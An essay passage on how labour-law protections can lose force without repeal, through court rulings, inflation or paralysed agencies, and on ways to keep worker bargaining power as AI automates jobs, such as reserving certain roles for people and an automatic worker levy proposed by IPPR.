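A statute stays in force until legislators repeal it, which takes time and votes, but it can lose much of its effect without being repealed. The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 declared that nothing in it should diminish the right to strike, but three years later the Supreme Court accepted that employers could permanently replace strikers. Inflation can also weaken a law. If prices rise by 3% a year and legislators never raise the $500 penalty in California's dismissal rule, the penalty will be worth about $277 in today's money after 20 years.

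Constitutional rights are harder to abolish, but Louisiana's voting rolls show that a government can defeat their purpose without changing the text. What a right protects also matters. France and Italy both recognise a right to strike in their constitutions, which can protect strikers from dismissal but can't make an employer need their labour. A constitution that reserved arrests, criminal trials and lawmaking for people would oblige the state to keep relying on them for that work.

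Korinek and Suh model something similar with "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society chooses to keep for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. The judges and police officers in such jobs would also have a personal interest in defending the rule. However, Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation to raise wages means giving up a growing share of output, so the temptation to abandon such a rule would grow too.

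Institutions can outlast the groups that created them if they produce new defenders. In *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996), Paul Pierson argued that welfare programmes survived the decline of the unions that helped win them because recipients organised to protect their benefits. American union membership fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, but Social Security grew. When President George W. Bush tried to move part of it into private accounts in 2005, neither chamber of Congress voted on the plan, although his party controlled both. AARP, an organisation of about 35 million older Americans, had campaigned against it. AARP also offers its members discounts and insurance, which are selective incentives of the kind Olson described.

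This is the most encouraging evidence that protection can survive a loss of bargaining power at work. But pensioners defended Social Security with votes, so it doesn't show that an institution would survive if votes lost their influence too.

Even an institution with staff can be unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the 1935 act, had hundreds of employees but too few board members to decide cases for most of 2025, after President Trump dismissed a board member. An institution is safer if no single official can stop its work and its funding doesn't depend on an annual budget.

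*Strike while AI is hot*, a paper from the British think tank IPPR, proposes automatically enrolling workers in a levy that would pay for training and representation. Workers could spend their share on a union, legal help or another accredited organisation, and keep it when they changed jobs. If 30 million workers each contributed £1 a month, the fund would collect £360 million a year. But a levy on pay would bring in less as people lost work, just when they needed representation most. The fund could cover the shortfall by saving part of its income while employment was high, or by drawing on a tax on AI use.
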